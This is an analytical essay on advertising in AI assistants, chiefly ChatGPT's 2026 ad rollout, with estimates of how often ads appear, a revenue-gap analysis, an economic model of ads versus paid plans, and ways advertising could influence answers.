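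Patience is almost certainly needed with AI assistants too. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. In a 26 March update to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), it reported no effect on its measures of consumer trust and said that users seldom dismissed the ads. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI says ChatGPT users are dismissing ads 50% less often since February* (2026) reports that the dismissal rate had halved by June, which OpenAI took as a sign that the ads had become more relevant.

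That may be right, but people who have learned to ignore ads don't dismiss them either. OpenAI could tell the two explanations apart with Google's method, by showing the same ads to people who have seen ChatGPT's ads for months and to similar people who have rarely seen any. If the experienced users dismiss fewer ads but also click on fewer, they have probably stopped looking. Pandora's listeners took longer to react fully to its ads than any test of ChatGPT's ads could have run, even by December 2026.

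## How much advertising do AI assistants carry now?

ChatGPT shows at most one ad unit below a response. Outside estimates of how often it showed one in mid-2026 range from about 3% to 51%. Google runs ads in its AI search products, often two to an answer. Microsoft sells ads in Copilot, and Meta uses what people tell its assistant to choose the ads they see on Facebook and Instagram.

### From a "last resort" to 89 countries

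In May 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience at Harvard that he hated ads. He called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" and described advertising as a "last resort" for the company (Deda, 2026, *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*). By late 2025 OpenAI was developing ads. On 2 December Altman declared a "code red", an internal emergency, and paused the work, but OpenAI announced its plans for ads on 16 January 2026 (PPC Land, *ChatGPT ads finally leave the US*).

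OpenAI's test of ads in ChatGPT began in the United States on 9 February, for logged-in adults on the Free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. Advertisers paid $60 per thousand impressions and had to commit at least $200,000. Within six weeks, the ads were bringing in more than $100 million on an annualized basis, from more than 600 advertisers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Advertising to More Markets After US Pilot*. On 5 May, OpenAI introduced a self-serve Ads Manager and let advertisers bid per click (*New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026).

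Ads went live in the United Kingdom in June, and *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced 31 European countries for late August. On 31 August OpenAI reported a run rate of $1 billion in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By 21 October ads were available in 89 countries and over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 20,000 advertisers for late August, which would mean a fivefold rise in under two months. But the October figure includes everyone who has ever run a campaign, and some of them have surely stopped. (The Information also puts the number of countries at 83, but it counts 63 in September, and 26 more makes 89.)

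OpenAI has more ad space than it can sell. In early November it signed deals with Magnite and PubMatic to fill unused ad space on ChatGPT, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*. Both companies make software that lets advertisers buy space across many websites. Pandora also had more audio ad space than it could sell. If OpenAI can't find a suitable ad for many of the responses where it would be willing to show one, ad frequency could rise a good deal without any change in its rules.

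### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

Advertisers on ChatGPT don't bid on keywords. They write "context hints", which are short descriptions of the conversations where their product might be relevant, and set the most they will pay for a click or a thousand showings. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics* suggests starting with a maximum of $3–5 a click. OpenAI explained the rest of the process in October 2026, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes these steps:

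1. Software turns the conversation into search queries and into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning. It uses both to look for ads that might fit.
2. A language model trained for the purpose reads the conversation and nominates candidates.
3. Separate checks test whether each candidate is eligible, relevant and likely to interest the user. Filters apply the advertiser's targeting and OpenAI's policies, keep campaigns within budget and remove duplicates.
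4. An auction picks the winner and sets the price.
5. A last check can still drop an ad that seems inappropriate or arrives too late. Another model writes a neutral introduction, and the labelled ad appears below the response.

The model in the second step uses several turns of the conversation (Osmundson, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, 2026). This may be why two thirds of ads appear after the user's second prompt or later (Similarweb, *How ChatGPT Ads Are Reshaping Paid Search*). For example, someone who asks about accounting software might then mention having three employees and a tight budget, which gives the system much more information for choosing an ad. OpenAI may also draw on past chats and saved memories, unless the user turns personalization off. OpenAI says that none of this affects the answer, which a separate system writes.

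The auction is second-price and weighted by relevance, much like Google's. This seems to be a change from the February test, when OpenAI said that if several advertisers were competing, it would first show the one most relevant to the chat. Its current help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, says it considers relevance and bids together. Bids mattered less in February, when the few advertisers paid a high fixed price.

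Ads are still matched to prompts rather loosely. Deda, who works for the search software company SE Ranking, reports a test of 50,006 commercial prompts in the United States on 23 July. About 14% of the ads were no closer in meaning to their prompt than an ad picked at random. A request for the best dating apps for a serious relationship came with an ad for a clothing retailer. Stannp, a direct-mail advertising company, was the top advertiser on news and politics prompts, probably because many of those were about newspaper subscriptions and the system connected "subscription" with "mail". Loose matching helps fill ad slots that would otherwise be empty, as broader keyword matching did at Google.

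ChatGPT advertisers also face less competition than Google's. In one week of July, the most contested US prompts attracted 23 advertisers each, according to PPC Land's *Adthena counts 7,378 ChatGPT advertisers as placements grow 97x in a quarter* (2026), compared with the hundreds that bid in competitive Google auctions. Those prompts were mostly about software for Airbnb hosts. With fewer bidders, OpenAI has more room to raise prices by adjusting its auction settings, as Google did.

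### Who doesn't see ads

OpenAI shows no ads on its Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu plans, in Temporary Chats, or to users it knows or predicts are under 18. People on the Free plan can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation. The test began with logged-in users only, but by May US advertisers could reach logged-out users too, according to Digiday's *'Expand thoughtfully'*.

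Ads are also not supposed to appear near sensitive topics, including personal health, mental health and politics, but this rule covers less than it may seem to. In the SE Ranking test, ads appeared on 29% of healthcare prompts and 29% of news and politics prompts, slightly more often than on the whole sample. These prompts were commercial, though, and an ad beside a question about newspaper subscriptions doesn't obviously break a rule about politics. In February OpenAI ruled out ads near "sensitive or regulated topics like health", but its wording is now narrower and refers to "personal health". It also accepts some health and financial advertisers that meet its criteria.

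### Why estimates run from 3% to 51%

OpenAI doesn't publish how often ChatGPT shows ads, so the available figures come from companies that sell data or software to advertisers. The lowest is 3.3%, from the search data company Adthena (PPC Land, *UK advertisers face zero ChatGPT ad share, Adthena data show*, 2026). The highest is 51%, from cloro's *ChatGPT Ads Penetration Study* (2026). The marketing company Evertune's figure is about 12.5% (Robinson, *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses*, 2026).

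| Measured by | Period in 2026 | What it counted | Ad frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adthena, in PPC Land | Given as June | 845,528 queries in five countries | 3.3% (US 4.5%) |
| Robinson, for Evertune | 21 May to 8 June | 401,000 responses in 12 categories | 13% |
| Similarweb | May, then June | US desktop use | 14%, then 26% |
| cloro | Week to 3 July | US responses, with a lean towards commercial topics | 51% |
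| Adthena, in PPC Land | Released 22 July | US | 24.7% |
| Deda, for SE Ranking | 23 July | 50,006 commercial prompts in the US | 25.9% |

Adthena's 3.3% average includes 169,560 queries in the United Kingdom, none of which returned an ad. Without them it would be 4.1%. PPC Land found the zero puzzling, because ads went live there on 6 June and another part of the same Adthena report described them. The data may predate that launch. Adthena's *The ChatGPT Ads blind spot every search team is missing* gives what look like the same results for March to May (4.5% in the United States, 1.6% in Australia, and no ads in roughly 170,000 UK queries). If the 3.3% comes from those months, there were no UK ads to find, and much of the US sample came from before self-serve buying. Adthena's later figure of 24.7% would then reflect real growth more than a change of method.

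Ad frequency also seems to have varied widely. Across all the countries it monitors, cloro found ads on 0.4% of responses in late April, 26.5% on 26 May, 0.05% on 14 June and about 19% in early July. Evertune's test covered the end of the May spike and the start of the June slump, so its 13% may be the average of a very high rate and a very low one. But Similarweb found more ads in June than in May, which is hard to reconcile with three weeks of almost none. OpenAI may have temporarily stopped showing ads to automated visitors like cloro's while still showing them to people. Similarweb seems to measure real use, since it also reports what users do after they see an ad.

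The Similarweb article contradicts itself about the size of the rise. It opens by giving 26% for both May and June, but later gives 14% for May and says the rate nearly doubled. PPC Land also quotes 14%, so the opening figure for May is almost certainly an error. A bigger problem is that the article switches between the share of responses with ads and the share of conversations with ads, which can be very different. If the average conversation has four responses and 26% of conversations contain a single ad, only 6.5% of responses carry one.

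Ad rates also depend on which prompts are tested. Evertune's rates ran from 6.7% for games to 17.8% for home and garden. SE Ranking's ran from about 13% for relationships to 38% for business, and cloro's sample contains many questions about business software and brand comparisons. Most of what people ask an assistant is probably less commercial than any of these samples. OpenAI says that 20% of its users show "commercial intent", according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI says ChatGPT ad revenues have grown 25% in weeks*. The share of Google queries that are commercial is also 20%, but OpenAI's figure counts users rather than requests, and a user who asks about one purchase may also make many requests that have nothing to do with buying.

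By July, ads probably appeared with about a quarter of commercial questions from free users in the United States, and with a much smaller share of all responses. OpenAI's revenue allows a rough check. If a click costs $4 and users click on 0.5% of ads, which is Similarweb's figure for June, a thousand showings earn $20. At that rate, $1 billion in annual revenue corresponds to about 50 billion showings, or just under one a week for each of ChatGPT's billion weekly users. The true number could easily be two or three times as high, because $4 is the middle of OpenAI's suggested range for maximum bids and winners often pay less than their maximum. It would also be higher in the United States, where the ads had been running longest. Even so, the average user was seeing very few ads in August, though people comparing business software were seeing many.

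All the companies in the table sell tools for tracking or buying ChatGPT advertising, so they have a reason to make it look important. Their figures also predate the European launch and the new ad formats that came out in the autumn.

### Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode

Google runs ads in AI Mode and in AI Overviews, which are summaries above the ordinary results. Ads inside AI Overviews are still rare. Adthena first found them in November 2025, on 13 of 25,000 results pages. In its 2026 data, 0.16% of US AI Overviews carry ads. These overviews appear on 18% of searches, so about three searches in 10,000 show an ad inside one.

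Google can still place its usual text and shopping ads elsewhere on a page with an AI Overview, so people may see many ads even if few appear inside the overview. In cloro's spring data, searches that produced an AI Overview were about four times as likely to have an ordinary sponsored result as an ad inside the overview.

Google's AI Mode carried almost twice as many ads per prompt as ChatGPT in SE Ranking's tests. SE Ranking had run its commercial prompts through AI Mode earlier, and 29.5% of them returned ads, close to ChatGPT's 25.9%. But 71% of the AI Mode answers with ads had two side by side, while ChatGPT never showed more than one. In total, SE Ranking counted 25,243 ads in AI Mode and 12,974 in ChatGPT, or 0.50 and 0.26 per prompt. Google's ad load may have risen since, as the AI Mode answer with four sponsored placements in November suggests.

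The two companies also show ads on different kinds of prompts. In AI Mode, half of the education and travel prompts had ads, compared with about 15% in ChatGPT. Healthcare ads were more common in ChatGPT, where they appeared on 28.7% of prompts, compared with 2.6% in AI Mode. Google has had more than 20 years to work out rules for medical advertising and to sign up travel companies, so both differences may shrink as OpenAI's business matures.

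Adthena found the opposite, with ads more frequent in ChatGPT (24.7% in the US) than in AI Mode (5.8%). The two companies used different prompts, and a sample with more medical questions and fewer travel questions would make Adthena's result more likely. Neither comparison accounts for ChatGPT's paying users, who see no ads.

### Other assistants

cloro had found no ads in Google's Gemini app, Microsoft Copilot or xAI's Grok by July 2026. But it had found none in AI Mode either, where SE Ranking counted thousands, so its monitoring clearly misses some ads. Copilot is a likely second case. Microsoft has run ads in its chatbot since 2023, when the product was called Bing Chat, and *LLM Ads Explained* (2026) reports that companies can reach Copilot users through the Microsoft campaigns they already have. For Gemini the result is more believable, because Google said in December 2025 that the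 app had no ads and that it had no plans to add them. Elon Musk told advertisers in August 2025 that they would be able to pay to appear in Grok's suggestions, but it is unclear how much has come of this.

Amazon began testing ads in Rufus, its shopping assistant, in 2024. In 2025, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that he also saw room for ads in Alexa+, the new version of its voice assistant. Ads are easy to sell in a shopping assistant because nearly every question is commercial, and Amazon already has the advertisers.

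Meta can use its assistant to earn more from the ads in its feeds even if the assistant's own ad load is zero. In October 2025 it announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to choose the posts and ads they see on its other apps. Someone who chats about hiking, for example, might later see ads for hiking boots on Instagram. Meta said it would not use conversations about topics such as religion, health, politics or sexual orientation, and it left out the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea at first. People who use Meta AI elsewhere can't opt out.

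### Is this faster than search and social media?

OpenAI has built its ad business much faster than earlier companies built theirs.

| Step | ChatGPT | An earlier service |
|---|---|---|
| First ads to charging by the click | 12 weeks | Google AdWords, 16 months |
| First ads to businesses of all sizes | 12 weeks, in the US | Instagram, nearly two years |
| First ads to about 90 countries | Just over 8 months | Apple's App Store search ads, about 8 years |

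OpenAI has moved this quickly partly because it started with hundreds of millions of users and with advertisers who already knew how to run online campaigns. Google in 2000 had to persuade businesses that search ads worked and teach them how to buy the ads. In March OpenAI connected ChatGPT to Criteo, an advertising technology company with about 17,000 clients, and in April Adthena released a free tool for copying Google campaigns into ChatGPT.

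The number of ads has grown mainly because ads appear more often and in more countries. Adthena says placements rose 97-fold from April to June, though it hasn't given the starting number. Each response is still limited to one ad unit, but a unit can now show more than one product. Until August, according to Digiday, an ad showed one product from one advertiser, and then OpenAI introduced carousels that show several products side by side. Most ways of counting ads would treat a carousel as a single ad. Digiday's *Brands can now customize how their ads appear in ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI has also tested larger images and buttons such as "shop now".

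In September OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which let a user who clicks on an ad start a conversation with an agent that the advertiser sponsors, according to *Reimagining advertising with AI*. In October it announced a "new visual ad format" that appears while ChatGPT is generating an image (*Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026). The ad can include several pictures from one advertiser, and it disappears when the user's own image is ready. The user is already waiting, so the ad takes little extra time. It is the first ChatGPT ad to appear before the thing the user asked for. *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) describes the format as one for when prompts are processing, starting with image generation, so it could also be used during other slow tasks.

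Ad targeting has also become more precise. By the end of August, advertisers could target ads by location and device, upload lists of customers to reach, and ask OpenAI to look for people likely to buy rather than just click. In October, OpenAI gained the ability to rewrite an advertiser's headline, resize its pictures or translate its text to make the ad more relevant, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026).

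Meanwhile, the price per thousand showings (CPM) fell from $60 at launch to as little as $25 by mid-April. At a click-through rate of 0.5%, a bid of $3–5 a click is worth only $15–25 per thousand showings. That rate was down from 0.68% in May and is far below the roughly 6.4% that Similarweb gives for Google search ads. SE Ranking's own campaigns had a higher rate, 1.3%, but got very few sign-ups, perhaps because the professionals it wanted to reach pay for ad-free plans. So far this looks more like Meta in 2019 and 2020, when it showed more ads at lower prices, than like Google after 2016.

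## How much more ad revenue do assistant makers need?

OpenAI has told investors to expect $100 billion in ad revenue in 2030. To get there, it would have to earn roughly as much from each user as Google and Meta do. In August 2026 it was earning about $1 a year per weekly user, and showing more ads could probably close only part of that gap.

### OpenAI's finances in late 2026

OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50% more than in the second, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports an operating loss of $10.9 billion for the quarter, excluding employees' stock pay. Including stock pay, the loss was $13.5 billion, so OpenAI had about $2.35 in expenses for every dollar of revenue.

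Revenue growth then stalled. Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026) puts the annualized run rate at about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and some 20% below what OpenAI had expected. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, roughly 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. One of Forlini's sources puts its reserves at $130 billion, which would last about three years at that rate.

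More than 100 million people pay for OpenAI's products, and consumers bring in about half its revenue, according to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). OpenAI has about a billion weekly users, so roughly one in ten pays. If consumers account for $25 billion a year and $1 billion to $2 billion of that comes from ads, the average paying user brings in around $230 a year.

Ads are still a small business by comparison. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said ad revenue was running at $2 billion a year before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The lower figure, about 4% of OpenAI's total revenue, is the safer guide because advertisers spend heavily around Cyber Monday.

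Some assistant makers need ads less. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes Claude and sells mainly to businesses, lost only $567 million in the same quarter. Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of ads. Google can pay for its assistant with revenue from search ads.

### What OpenAI has promised investors

In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) published the ad revenue OpenAI expected: $2.5 billion in 2026, $11 billion in 2027, $25 billion in 2028, $53 billion in 2029 and $100 billion in 2030, by which time it hoped to have 2.75 billion weekly users. OpenAI has since raised its forecast of total revenue for 2026 to $35 billion and expects about $105 billion in 2027, according to *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026), which gives no new figure for ads.

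OpenAI will almost certainly miss the 2026 projection if it meant revenue for the year. The ads were running at $100 million a year in March, $1 billion at the end of August and $2 billion before the holidays. Suppose OpenAI had earned each of those rates throughout the period leading up to it, and keeps earning at the $3 billion rate until the end of December. The year's total would still be only about $1.2 billion. (If the projection meant the run rate at the end of the year, OpenAI has already beaten it.)

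OpenAI's later targets require faster growth in ad revenue than Google or Meta achieved. Google's ad revenue first passed $100 billion in 2018, 18 years after it launched AdWords, and Meta's did in 2021. OpenAI plans to reach that level in less than five years. Analysts disagree about whether it can. In July, the research firm EMARKETER doubted the targets, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's ambitious ad revenue goals look like AI-generated money, analysis says* (2026), while New Street Research projected more than $100 billion, according to MediaPost's *How Do You Top $100B In Ad Revenue* (2026).

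OpenAI's need for ad revenue depends mostly on how the rest of its business does. It expects ads to bring in only about a tenth of its revenue in 2027. But if its other revenue came in 10% below forecast, the shortfall would be more than $9 billion, nearly as much as it expects from ads. Ads should matter far more by 2030. In February, Fortune (2026) reported a forecast of $280 billion in total revenue for that year, and $100 billion in ad revenue would be over a third of it.

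A profitable company can feel this pressure too. Google was very profitable in 2019, when it declared a code yellow because search revenue was below forecast. OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in 2027, and after that it will have to explain its revenue to shareholders every quarter.

### What Google and Meta earn per user

Google Search and some related services earned $224.5 billion in 2025. Google doesn't publish how many people use its search engine, but assuming there are four to five billion, it earned $45–56 from each. Meta's ad revenue of $161 billion in 2024 was about $48 for each of the roughly 3.3 billion people who used one of its apps on an average day. Facebook alone earned $3.18 a month per user in 2022, or $38 a year.

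OpenAI's target is $36 per weekly user if it reaches 2.75 billion of them, and $50 if it has only two billion. Comparisons with Meta are loose because Meta counts daily users across its apps and monthly users for Facebook. A service has more weekly users than daily ones, so Meta's $48 per daily user would be lower if measured per weekly user.

The averages also combine countries with very different revenue per user. In the last quarter of 2023, Facebook earned $68 per user in the United States and Canada but less than $6 in Asia and the Pacific. If most of OpenAI's next billion users live in poorer countries, they will make the total easier to reach but lower the average. OpenAI would then need well over $50 from each American user.

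### Working out the gap

The size of the gap depends on several assumptions, so here is each step with its own.

1. In August, OpenAI's ads were running at $1 billion a year. Dividing by about a billion weekly users gives $1 each. This counts everyone, including subscribers who see no ads and people in countries where ads hadn't started.
2. In 2030, $100 billion from a hypothetical two billion users would be $50 each, a fifty-fold rise.
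3. Similarweb found ads on 26% of ChatGPT responses in June. Showing one on every response would multiply the number by 3.8, and revenue too, if the extra ads earned as much as the existing ones.
4. Dividing 50 by 3.8 leaves a thirteen-fold rise that must come from somewhere else.

The answer moves a lot when the assumptions change.

| Assumptions | Rise needed per user | Left after ad frequency has risen |
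|---|---|---|
| As above | 50-fold | 13-fold |
| 2.75 billion users in 2030, as OpenAI hopes | 36-fold | 9.5-fold |
| Ads on 5% of responses worldwide in August, not 26% | 50-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Ads never go beyond 40% of responses | 50-fold | 32-fold |
| Starting from November's $2 billion | 25-fold | 6.5-fold or more |

The third row matters because the 26% is for desktop use in the United States, where ads had been running longest. Many other markets had only just opened at the end of August, so the worldwide share was surely lower. The 5% is a guess. Opening new countries is an easy way for OpenAI to grow, but it can open each country only once.

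The fourth row is probably closer to what will happen by 2030. Putting an ad on every response would mean showing ads far more often than Google does, since about 80% of its queries carry none. The extra ads would also earn less. In the Android app store experiment, showing six ads on a search brought in only 43% more revenue than showing one.

So most of the increase would have to come from other parts of the revenue identity, such as the click-through rate. Similarweb's figures are 0.5% for ChatGPT ads and about 6.4% for Google's search ads, which is about thirteen times as high. Matching Google's rate would be enough to close the gap in the first row, which is also about thirteenfold. But Google gets its rate on commercial searches, so ChatGPT is unlikely to match it across all its responses.

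A mixture is more plausible. If the average response carried 1.5 ads instead of one, people clicked three times as often, clicks cost 50% more and each person used ChatGPT twice as much, revenue would rise 13.5-fold. Only the first of these changes adds to ad load. Commissions on purchases could help OpenAI too, though they might not count towards the ad target. If the average user spent $500 a year through ChatGPT and OpenAI kept 2%, it would earn $10 from each. (These numbers are invented.)

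### What each response costs

One more search costs Google very little, but an assistant has to compute every response, and a long one can take many times as much computing as a short one.

The figures above give a rough break-even point. If ads earn $20 per thousand showings and appear on 26% of responses, a thousand responses bring in $5.20, or about half a cent each. If ads appear on only 5%, each response brings in a tenth of a cent. A response loses money if it costs more to compute than it brings in. A quick answer from a small model may well cost less, but a long research task could cost far more.

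Falling costs should give OpenAI less reason to show a second ad, because if the cost of a response halves, ads have to bring in only half as much to pay for it. But OpenAI may spend the savings on better models and longer answers for its free users, in which case the cost of a typical response won't fall. Cheaper responses also encourage people to ask for more of them.

OpenAI has also committed to buying computing in advance, under contracts it expects to cost about $750 billion up to 2030, according to 杨. Once it has paid for the capacity, another response costs it almost nothing until the capacity is full, much as another search costs Google almost nothing. OpenAI then has a strong reason to fill the capacity with people who see ads, because it owes the same amount whether or not they come.

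### Choosing between ads, money and fewer messages

ChatGPT users can see ads, turn them off on the Free plan and get fewer messages, or pay for an ad-free plan. The cheapest ad-free plan, Plus, costs $20 a month in the United States.

A Plus subscriber brings in $240 a year, so at present someone who upgrades to avoid ads is worth far more to OpenAI than someone who keeps seeing them. Even if ads brought in $50 a year per person, one upgrade would match the ad revenue from nearly five people. OpenAI therefore has to consider how ads on its cheap plans affect sales of its expensive ones.

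Ji and colleagues model this choice. Each person in their model has a number θ between 0 and 1 for how much they value good answers, and the company can't see it. The company offers plans that differ in quality *q*, in price, and in ad intensity *a*, which runs from 0 for no ads to 1 for as many as the product can hold. A plan is worth this much to a user:

*benefit = θ × q × (1 − δa) − price*

Here δ is the share of the quality that a full load of ads destroys, for example by making the advice less trustworthy. From each user, the company gets the price plus this ad revenue:

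*ad revenue = λqa + r(a − a²/2)*

The λ term grows as answers improve, and the *r* term is what ads earn regardless of answer quality. Computing costs the company q²/2, so each improvement in quality costs more than the last.

Without ads, the company gives the less interested half of its users nothing useful. They would pay a little for a basic plan, but some buyers of the expensive plan would switch to it unless the company cut the expensive plan's price. With ads, a better basic plan earns more from advertisers, and the ads make that plan less tempting to people who care about quality.

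The table uses one of the paper's own examples, with δ = 0.6, λ = 0.2 and r = 0.15.

| Users, from least to most interested in quality | Subscriptions only | With ads | Result for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 25% | Nothing useful | Full ads, still nothing useful | No change |
| Next 25% | Nothing useful | Full ads, useful service | Better off |
| Next 17% | Ad-free service | Full ads, more capable service | Better off |
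| Next 18% | Ad-free service | Some ads, worse service | Worse off |
| Top 15% | Ad-free service | The same service at a higher price | Worse off |

The last row is the surprising one, since these people never see an ad. They lose because the plans below theirs have become worse, which makes switching down less attractive and lets the company charge them more. In this example, the formulas give a price increase of about 5–8% for the same service.

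### Can a limit on ads help users?

A regulator could cap ad intensity, but the company would respond by changing quality and prices. Ji and colleagues add up the benefit to all users in a second example, in which ads do much more damage (δ = 0.9, λ = 0.5, r = 0.18).

| Rule | Total benefit to users |
|---|---|
| No cap | 0.032 |
| Ads banned | 0.042 |
| Ad intensity capped at 0.78 | 0.049 |

A moderate cap on ads does best because it makes the cheap plans more pleasant while leaving enough ad revenue to fund them. People on the most expensive plans also benefit, because having a better cheap alternative lowers the price they pay. If the cap is much tighter, the company stops providing useful service to many people on the cheapest plans, which can leave users worse off than a ban on ads would.

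The result doesn't hold in the first example, where even a slight cap would reduce the total benefit because some of the people who had just gained service through ads would lose it. The cap also applies to the model's measure of ad intensity, which covers anything about advertising that makes answers less useful. A rule against more than one ad per response might have little effect on that intensity.

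### When computing gets cheaper

Cheaper computing leaves everyone in the model at least as well off as before. The company improves its plans, and because ads do more harm to a better plan, it removes some of the ads. In the first example, halving the cost of quality raises the ad-free share of users from 15% to 22%.

Ad revenue can still go up. People on the fully ad-supported plans see as many ads as before, but those ads appear beside better answers and earn more. In a version where each improvement in quality adds less to the value of ads than the one before, halving the cost raised total ad revenue by 3.6%, even though nobody saw more ads. The increase isn't guaranteed, and a smaller cost reduction may lower ad revenue.

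In an extension with three groups of users, a rise in the value of ads themselves, by contrast, first leads the company to offer useful service to the lowest group. As λ keeps rising, the plans become more alike, until everyone gets the best quality and a full load of ads for free. ChatGPT is far from that point, with subscribers worth around $230 and ads worth a dollar or two. But if ads earned OpenAI far more than people would pay to avoid them, it would have little reason to keep selling an ad-free plan.

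### How much depends on there being one company?

The model has a single company, and its users' only alternative is to go without. To test how competition might change the results, Ji and colleagues make the company give some weight to its users' benefit. More profitable ads still raise the price of ad-free service at every weight. But it becomes harder for everyone on the fully ad-supported plans to gain, and in the first example some of them lose once users' benefit counts for more than half as much as profit.

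This is a fairly easy test, as the paper acknowledges, because customers never leave for a rival. A Plus subscriber who finds the cheaper ChatGPT plans full of ads can pay for Claude instead. OpenAI would then struggle to raise the price of Plus just because its cheaper plans had become worse. Of the paper's findings, the one I'd trust least outside a monopoly is therefore that ad-free subscribers end up worse off.

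The finding about people who had no service is also open to doubt, because many of them could use an assistant that Google funds with its search revenue.

The model also leaves out people who dislike ads but don't care much about quality, because it assumes that the people most bothered by ads are also those who value good answers most. ChatGPT's option of fewer messages without ads suits the people the model leaves out. They may be rare, judging by Facebook, where ads take away little of the service's value and almost nobody in Europe has paid for the ad-free version. Most ChatGPT subscriptions aren't evidence either way, because many subscribers were already paying for better models and higher limits before ChatGPT had any ads.

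Finally, the company in the model announces its plans and sticks to them. Apple showed one ad per App Store search for more than nine years and then added more. Someone who chooses the Go plan today knows its price and roughly how many ads it shows, but OpenAI hasn't promised to keep either the same.

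## Could advertising change what an assistant says?

Experiments with prototypes show that a company could easily use an assistant's answers to sell things, and that most users wouldn't notice. The companies behind the largest assistants say they don't do this. But their promises mostly cover paid changes to an answer, and advertising can influence an assistant in other ways.

### Five degrees of influence

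Suppose someone asks an assistant why their laptop is slow. Advertising could affect what happens next to five different degrees:

1. **A labelled ad beside an untouched answer.** The assistant explains how to free up memory, and an ad for a new laptop appears below.
2. **Design that creates more chances to show ads.** The explanation is the same, but the assistant ends by offering to compare new laptops, which is a conversation advertisers will pay to appear in.
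3. **A paid mention inside the answer.** The explanation names one company's memory upgrade because that company paid.
4. **Ranking or framing that favours payers.** The assistant compares several laptops and puts the payer's first, or leaves out its poor battery life.
5. **An agent that buys from a paying seller.** The user asks the assistant to order the upgrade, and it chooses a shop that pays it a commission over a cheaper one that doesn't.

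Qiu and Mei collected the published rules of six AI products as of May 2026. For the products that show ads, the rules describe labelled ads separate from the answer.

| Product | What the company says |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Ads appear below the answer, carry a label and don't influence it |
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads appear below the answer, and an "ad voice" explains how they relate to the conversation |
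| Google AI Overviews | Ads can appear above, below and, in some countries, inside the overview |
| Meta AI | Conversations can affect the ads people see on Meta's other apps; Meta discloses no paid placement in the chat |
| Perplexity | Users can buy products in the chat, but advertisers can't pay to appear among related products |
| Claude | No ads, no influence from advertisers and no unrequested product placements |

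Qiu and Mei knew of no assistant on the market whose maker discloses auctioning space inside the generated text. But Copilot's "ad voice" and the short introductions that a model writes for ChatGPT's ads already blur the boundary between ads and generated text a little, because both present an advertiser's message in something like the assistant's own style.

OpenAI makes the most detailed promise of any company that sells these ads. It says that it optimizes answers for what is most helpful, that "ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you", and that this "will always remain true". Outsiders can check where the ads appear. *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, from the advertising industry body NAI, includes screenshots from May 2026 of labelled ads outside the answer. But a screenshot can't show whether the answer would have been different without the advertiser.

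If OpenAI keeps its promise, it can't sell mentions or rankings. The promise is less clear about how the assistant is designed. An offer to compare laptops may help the user, but it may also make money by prolonging the conversation. Two thirds of ChatGPT's ads appear after the second prompt or later, so longer conversations give OpenAI more chances to show them. Google's search staff faced a similar conflict during the 2019 Code Yellow, when the ads team wanted more searches.

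It is also unclear whether a purchase counts as an "answer". OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Perplexity have all been building ways to buy things through their assistants. A commission doesn't bias the assistant if every seller pays the same rate, but if some pay more, the company has a reason to favor those sellers.

### Auctioning part of an answer

Researchers have designed auctions that would let ads influence answers more directly than anything these companies say they run. Han and Dai (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising*, propose an auction before each new passage of an answer. Ads compete with unpaid sources, and the model uses the winning source to write the passage.

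Suppose someone asks for a weekend plan in Chicago. (All the numbers here are invented.) The system gives each possible source a relevance weight: 0.6 for an unpaid travel guide, 0.3 for a hotel's ad and 0.1 for a luggage maker's ad. The company also sets a value for the unpaid material, here 0.6. An ad can compete only if its bid per click reaches a reserve price:

*reserve price = value of unpaid material ÷ relevance of the ad*

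The hotel's reserve is $2, and the luggage maker's is $6 because its ad is less relevant. The hotel bids $4, so its ad is shown. The luggage maker bids $5, more than the hotel, but its ad is excluded because the bid is below its reserve.

With the luggage ad gone, the guide has two thirds of the remaining relevance and the hotel has one third. The auction then adjusts these shares for the hotel's bid:

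*chance of selection ∝ relevance share × e^(score/λ)*

The hotel's score is 1.33, its relevance share times its bid. The guide's score is 0.67, its value of 0.6 divided by the remaining relevance of 0.9. The constant λ controls how closely the auction keeps to relevance. If λ is 1, the hotel has a 49% chance of supplying the next passage, up from 33% on relevance alone. If the user then clicks, the hotel pays $2.33. Han and Dai's formula sets that price so that advertisers do best by bidding what a click is worth to them.

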